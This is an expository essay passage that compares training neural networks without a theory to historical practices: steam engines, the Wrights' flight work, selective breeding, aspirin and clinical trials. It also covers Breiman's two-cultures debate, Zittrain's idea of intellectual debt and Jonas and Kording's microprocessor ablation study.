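In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built the first widely used kind of steam engine, to pump water out of a coal mine. It repeated four steps:

1. Steam from a boiler filled a cylinder under a piston.
2. A jet of cold water condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum.
3. The outside air pushed the piston down, and a beam turned this movement into a lift of the pump at its other end.
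4. The weight of the pump rods pulled the piston back up, and steam entered again.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot published his theory of such engines in 1824, 112 years later. He argued that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it operates. In the modern version, the largest possible share is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and cooling water at 20°C, this is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Newcomen's engines turned roughly 1% of the heat into work at best, and nobody in 1712 could have calculated how much room there was for improvement. Carnot himself thought of heat as a fluid that the engine doesn't use up, and others corrected this mistake around 1850.

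LeCun is therefore right about thermodynamics, but historians such as David Wootton object that early engines already depended on science, because they worked by air pressure. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli had argued that the weight of the air holds up the mercury in a barometer. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke pumped the air out of two joined metal hemispheres, and teams of horses couldn't pull them apart. Denis Papin, who had worked with leading scientists, described in 1690 a cylinder in which condensing steam let the air push down a piston. Little evidence survives of what Newcomen had read, so historians disagree about how directly he drew on this work.

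An educated person in 1712 could explain why a steam engine's piston went down and estimate the force. With a perfect vacuum under a piston 50 centimetres across, the air presses down with the weight of about two tonnes. People who trained networks in the 1990s also had part of a theory, since they could use calculus to explain each small step of training.

Engineers also learned a great deal in the century before Carnot. Around 1770 John Smeaton varied the parts and settings of a small engine one at a time and roughly doubled the work that Newcomen-type engines got from their coal. Watt measured how much steam a model engine used and found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder after each jet of cold water. He therefore condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which more than halved the coal an engine needed. Rahimi and Recht wanted controlled experiments like these. The history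 of steam suggests that researchers can be patient about a complete theory but should measure carefully in the meantime.

The history of steam engines also supports caution about more powerful versions of a familiar machine. Newcomen's boilers held steam at little more than atmospheric pressure. After 1800 engineers built high-pressure engines, and many of their boilers burst, killing passengers on American steamboats. Decades of safe experience with low pressure had not prepared engineers for this danger, and experts disagreed about the causes. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia began experiments on the explosions in 1830, but Congress did not pass a strict inspection law until 1852.

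The comparison with steam engines fails at the level of individual parts. Newcomen or his helpers chose every valve and knew what it was for, but training determines what a hidden unit does, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out.

### Flight and LeCun's other examples

When Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider in 1901, it produced much less lift than they had calculated. They had used a standard formula:

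lift = k × wing area × speed² × a number for the wing's shape and angle

Engineers had long taken the value of k, the air pressure coefficient in the lift equation, from Smeaton's work on windmills. The Wright brothers concluded from their glider measurements that it was about 50% too high. They also built a small wind tunnel and compared about 200 model wings to get better figures for how a wing's shape and angle affect its lift. They practised steering with gliders before adding an engine, and flew a powered airplane in December 1903.

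The Wrights had a formula but no theory from which to derive the lift of a given wing. Martin Kutta published such a derivation in 1902, and Ludwig Prandtl's theory of complete wings followed during the First World War. Theory and practice developed together, partly because theorists had become interested in gliders. This supports LeCun's explanation of what attracts theorists more than it supports his claim that practice comes first.

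Some of LeCun's other examples are weaker. Dutch spectacle makers were selling telescopes in 1608, and Johannes Kepler explained how the two lenses worked together only three years later. LeCun also wrote that the computer preceded computer science, but Alan Turing described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Radio came before information theory, as LeCun noted, but after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which had predicted radio waves before anyone produced them.

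Simon and colleagues, who expect a theory of training to emerge, also cite steam engines and airplanes, but they stress what the later theories explained. Thermodynamics explained much more than engines, and aerodynamics helped people understand how birds fly. The researchers hope a theory of artificial networks will likewise help explain brains.

### Selective breeding

Training a network is more like breeding animals than like building an engine, because a breeder chooses among results without designing the mechanism that produces them. In the 18th century the English farmer Robert Bakewell greatly changed the shape and growth of his sheep by mating those with the qualities he wanted. Gregor Mendel didn't publish his laws of inheritance until 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900.

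Breeders later got a formula that predicts their progress without naming a single gene:

gain in the next generation = heritability × the parents' advantage

Heritability is the share of the differences between animals that, on average, passes to their offspring. If a flock averages 4 kilograms of wool, the chosen parents average 5, and heritability is 0.3, the lambs should average about 4.3 as adults. The laws that predict a language model's error from its size are similarly useful and explain just as little about the underlying mechanism.

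Breeding also shows how selecting for one quality can damage another. For about 70 years, tomato breeders favoured fruit that ripened evenly, because growers could more easily tell when to pick it. In 2012 Ann Powell and colleagues found that the mutation responsible disables a gene that helps unripe fruit make sugar, so the breeders had been making tomatoes less sweet without knowing it. A company that selects networks by their score on one test similarly risks making them worse in ways it doesn't measure.

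A breeder starts with an animal whose ancestors have survived for millions of years, and can change it only a little in each generation. Training a neural network starts from random weights, so there are no past generations to offer assurance about the result. Waiting for a theory is easier to justify when each step is small and the breeder can stop.

### Aspirin and the trials that replace an explanation

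Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, made a pure form of aspirin in 1897, and Bayer was selling it two years later. People had taken aspirin for over 70 years when John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. Many newer drugs also lack a full explanation. Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues reported in 2012 that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target, and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism of action.

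Regulators accept such drugs because of clinical trials. Since 1962, American law has required evidence from well-controlled studies that a new drug works, but the company doesn't have to show how it works. In a randomized trial, chance determines which patients get the drug, so the groups should otherwise differ only by luck. Treatment wasn't randomized in the records used for the pneumonia study, and doctors had given the asthmatic patients more intensive care.

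A held-out test is a much weaker substitute for an explanation than a clinical trial, because it measures how well a network's answers match the recorded ones, while a trial measures what happens to people who get the treatment. Researchers can run trials of networks too. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 80,000 Swedish women to have their breast X-rays read with or without the help of an AI system. Results published in 2023 showed that doctors who had this help found at least as many cancers as those who didn't, and did 44% less reading. That is good evidence for using the system in similar clinics, although it doesn't explain how the network recognizes a tumour.

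Drug trials can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of including no such case. Doctors began to link aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, only around 1980, after hundreds of millions of people had taken the drug over 80 years.

Drugs still need trials when their mechanism is known. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach, which explains why aspirin can damage it. Companies used this knowledge to design painkillers that would block only the form of the enzyme they associated with inflammation. Merck withdrew one of these, Vioxx, in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The mechanism was real, but it didn't explain all of the drug's effects. An accurate account of one circuit in a language model could similarly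 mislead people about what the whole model does.

The comparison with medicine is the best argument for using a network that nobody can explain, provided that people test it as thoroughly as they test drugs. But evidence about aspirin accumulates because the molecule is the same today as in 1899. When a company retrains or replaces a network, it can't assume that the old evidence still applies. A trial also covers a particular use, such as pain relief or reading breast X-rays, while people use one language model for more purposes than anyone could list in advance.

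### Breiman's defence of prediction

Doctors who prescribe a drug because it did well in trials are judging it by results. Leo Breiman, who had asked why large neural networks don't overfit, wanted statisticians to judge their models the same way. His *Statistical Modeling* (2001) describes two cultures among statisticians. One assumed a formula for how nature produced the data and then estimated its parameters. The other treated nature's mechanism as unknown and looked for any procedure, such as a neural network, that predicted new cases well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second.

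Breiman's main objection to assumed formulas was that conclusions drawn from them describe the formula and may be false of nature. The usual checks rarely exposed a bad formula when there were many inputs. Several formulas could also fit the data equally well but imply different things about which inputs mattered. Neural networks had the same problem. When Breiman trained a small one 100 times from different starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions, all with about the same test error and each giving a different picture of the data.

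Breiman tried to show that people can learn about nature from a model they can't interpret. His data covered 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, and included 19 facts about each patient. Always predicting survival would be wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression was wrong for 17.4%, and a random forest for 12.3%. To find out which facts mattered, he shuffled the values of one fact at a time among patients held out from training and counted how many more errors the forest made.

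| | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Error with all 19 facts | 17.4% | 12.3% |
| Facts that looked most important | numbers 7 and 11 | numbers 12 and 17 |
| Error with only those two facts | 22.9% | about 14% |

The forest did nearly as well with number 12 or number 17 alone, because the two carried almost the same information. The regression's choice did worse than predicting survival for everyone. With all 19 facts, though, the gap between the two methods was about eight patients, so the demonstration is modest. Breiman concluded that the goal was accurate information about nature, and that a model didn't have to be simple to provide it. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why a model worked.

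The statistician David Cox replied in the same issue. He accepted that prediction without an explanation could be best for jobs like forecasting floods a few hours ahead, where new cases closely resemble old ones. But people often want to predict what will happen under different conditions. Cox gave the example of how many cancers Americans would avoid if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays, and the pneumonia team faced a question of the same kind. For such questions, Cox thought, prediction becomes increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

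Bradley Efron, another leading statistician, accepted that a post office needs only correct addresses from handwritten envelopes. But he wrote that most statistical studies look for causes, and that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes". He also doubted that accuracy was as neutral a test as Breiman thought. He warned that new methods always look better than old ones because their inventors can easily choose favourable examples or put less effort into tuning the old method. His example was that support vector machines were supposed to be better than neural networks, which had been supposed to be better than logistic regression. After 2012, researchers came to consider neural networks better than support vector machines.

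In his rejoinder, Breiman agreed with Cox that a simple model could help when there was too little data or when conditions would change. He answered Efron that science moves from simple models to complex ones, and that physicists accept general relativity although its equations are much harder than Newton's. This is a poor comparison because general relativity has two advantages that a forest of 100 trees lacks: physicists know what each term in its equations stands for, and they can apply the equations to situations nobody has observed.

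Twenty years later, Kass sided with Cox and Efron in *The Two Cultures* (2021). He pointed out that testing a model on held-out cases means treating them as equivalent to the new cases that matter, which suits many business problems but is "staggeringly strange" in most of science. Scientists trust results that others have confirmed in related but different situations, such as with other equipment or in another species. Kass also thought Breiman had demanded too much of formulas, which can be useful without describing nature's real mechanism.

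### Intellectual debt

Breiman's advice to understand a model afterwards doesn't address what happens if nobody does. Zittrain (2019), in *Intellectual Debt*, compares answers without explanations to borrowed money. Someone who accepts a network's answers because they keep turning out right, without looking for a theory behind them, benefits immediately but still has to work out why the answers are right.

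Aspirin is a main example in a later book chapter, also called *Intellectual Debt*, which dates the explanation of the drug to 1995 rather than 1971. The later date fits the publication of the structure of the enzyme after aspirin had disabled it. Researchers explained the drug in stages, learning first what it prevents and later how it does so atom by atom. A longer excerpt in The Living Library adds deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Doctors had used it widely for over twenty years although, according to the excerpt, nobody could say how it works.

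Zittrain worried especially about debts that combine. People who understand how two drugs work can often predict whether taking both is dangerous. Without that understanding, they have to find out from patients, and a thousand drugs form 499,500 pairs. Networks can interact too. If a lender's network uses a score from another company's network, the lender's decisions may change when that company retrains its network, even though nobody at the lender has changed anything.

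The comparison with financial debt fits this risk well, but it fits the amount owed badly. A borrower knows how much she owes and that enough money will repay it, whereas nobody knows how much work it would take to explain a large language model. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that such a model may have no compact description, a full explanation may be impossible.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

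To explain why a practice works, researchers need methods that lead from measurements to an explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientists' methods on a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502. This was the processor in the Apple I computer, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Other people had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record the state of all its transistors, the tiny switches it is built from.

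The simulated chip ran the start of the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. For the ablation test, Jonas and Kording jammed each of 3,510 transistors in the "on" position, one at a time. They counted a game as broken if it failed to draw its first picture.

| Effect of jamming one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
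| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | about 1,560 |

A naive observer could conclude that some of the 186 transistors are "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Engineers know this is wrong, because transistors form general-purpose circuits, such as those that add two numbers. If only *Donkey Kong* needs to subtract before its first picture, for example, a fault in the subtraction circuit stops only that game. The same fault would stop any other game that needed to subtract by that point.

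The other methods gave results that looked just as impressive. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although none of the transistors Jonas and Kording showed as examples was directly related to brightness. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the registers, where the chip holds numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. In *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced all the activity to six components, much as Elman had done with his network, some components matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches were real, but they did little to explain how the chip processes information.

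The lesson for ablation studies of neural networks is that a part can be necessary for a task without being specialized for it. Which parts look specialized depends on the tasks tested. With three games, 186 transistors looked specialized, but a hundred games would have produced a different list. The results also depend on how a part is disabled, since jamming a switch on is different from removing it. Circuit scores in language models have the same weakness, because they also depend on these choices.

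Jonas and Kording thought the ablations would have meant far more if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was running, for instance by making it repeat one calculation, and if they had known in advance that processors contain circuits for addition. Network researchers can often get such control by choosing inputs that differ in only one respect, as in activation patching. Jonas and Kording also describe a demanding test of understanding, which is whether a person can replace a part with a synthetic one that does the same job. Nanda and colleagues came close to passing it when they replaced parts of their modular-addition network with formulas.

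A chip may be a poor stand-in for a brain or a trained network. Almost half of the transistors stopped every game when they failed, while NETtalk had no single essential unit. The simulation also covered only the first seconds of each game. Jonas and Kording accept that chips and brains differ, but argue that a method that can't make sense of a simple processor is unlikely to do better on a brain. That seems right as a minimum test, but passing it would prove less than failing it, because people designed the chip in modules with clear functions, and training need not produce such modules.

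### The same questions for every practice

The table compares the practices on four points that affect how long people can safely go without a theory.

| Practice | Did the object stay the same? | How soon did failures show? | Could people test parts separately? | Did theory come from studying it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steam engines | Mostly, for decades | Usually at once | Yes | Thermodynamics did, but the science of air pressure came first |
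| Aspirin | Yes | Rare harm took 80 years | Only partly, since it acts in a whole body | Largely |
| Selective breeding | It changed a little each generation | Visible faults soon, hidden ones after decades | Hardly, before genetics | Partly |
| Early aircraft | It changed with each design | At once | Yes | Partly |
| Trained networks | Yes, until someone retrains or replaces them | From at once to never, depending on the use | Yes, but the parts have no known jobs at first | Increasingly |

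The uses of neural networks differ most in how quickly failures show. The Wrights knew within seconds when a glider lacked lift, and a bank learns of a misread cheque when a customer complains. These cases support patience with the lack of theory, because the people using the device can correct it as they go. A lender gets no such correction when it wrongly refuses someone. A network used for lending is more like aspirin before 1980, but without the long record of use.

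Neural networks are easier to study than the older inventions were. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and every step of training, so the obstacle is complexity rather than a lack of access. Researchers can also copy a network exactly, damage the copy and start again, which Vane could not do with a patient. Waiting a century for a theory, as the users of steam engines did, would therefore be harder to excuse today, at least for people who have access to a network's weights, which most users of commercial models don't.

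LeCun's list of inventions also leaves out practices that turned out not to work. Doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years and had explanations for why it helped. In the 1830s Pierre Louis, a doctor in Paris, compared pneumonia patients bled early with those bled later, and found much less benefit than his colleagues claimed. Unexplained practices seem to deserve trust if we look only at successes such as steam engines and airplanes. Neural networks have an advantage over bloodletting because their builders have counted errors from the beginning, but that advantage disappears wherever people use a network without checking what happens afterwards.
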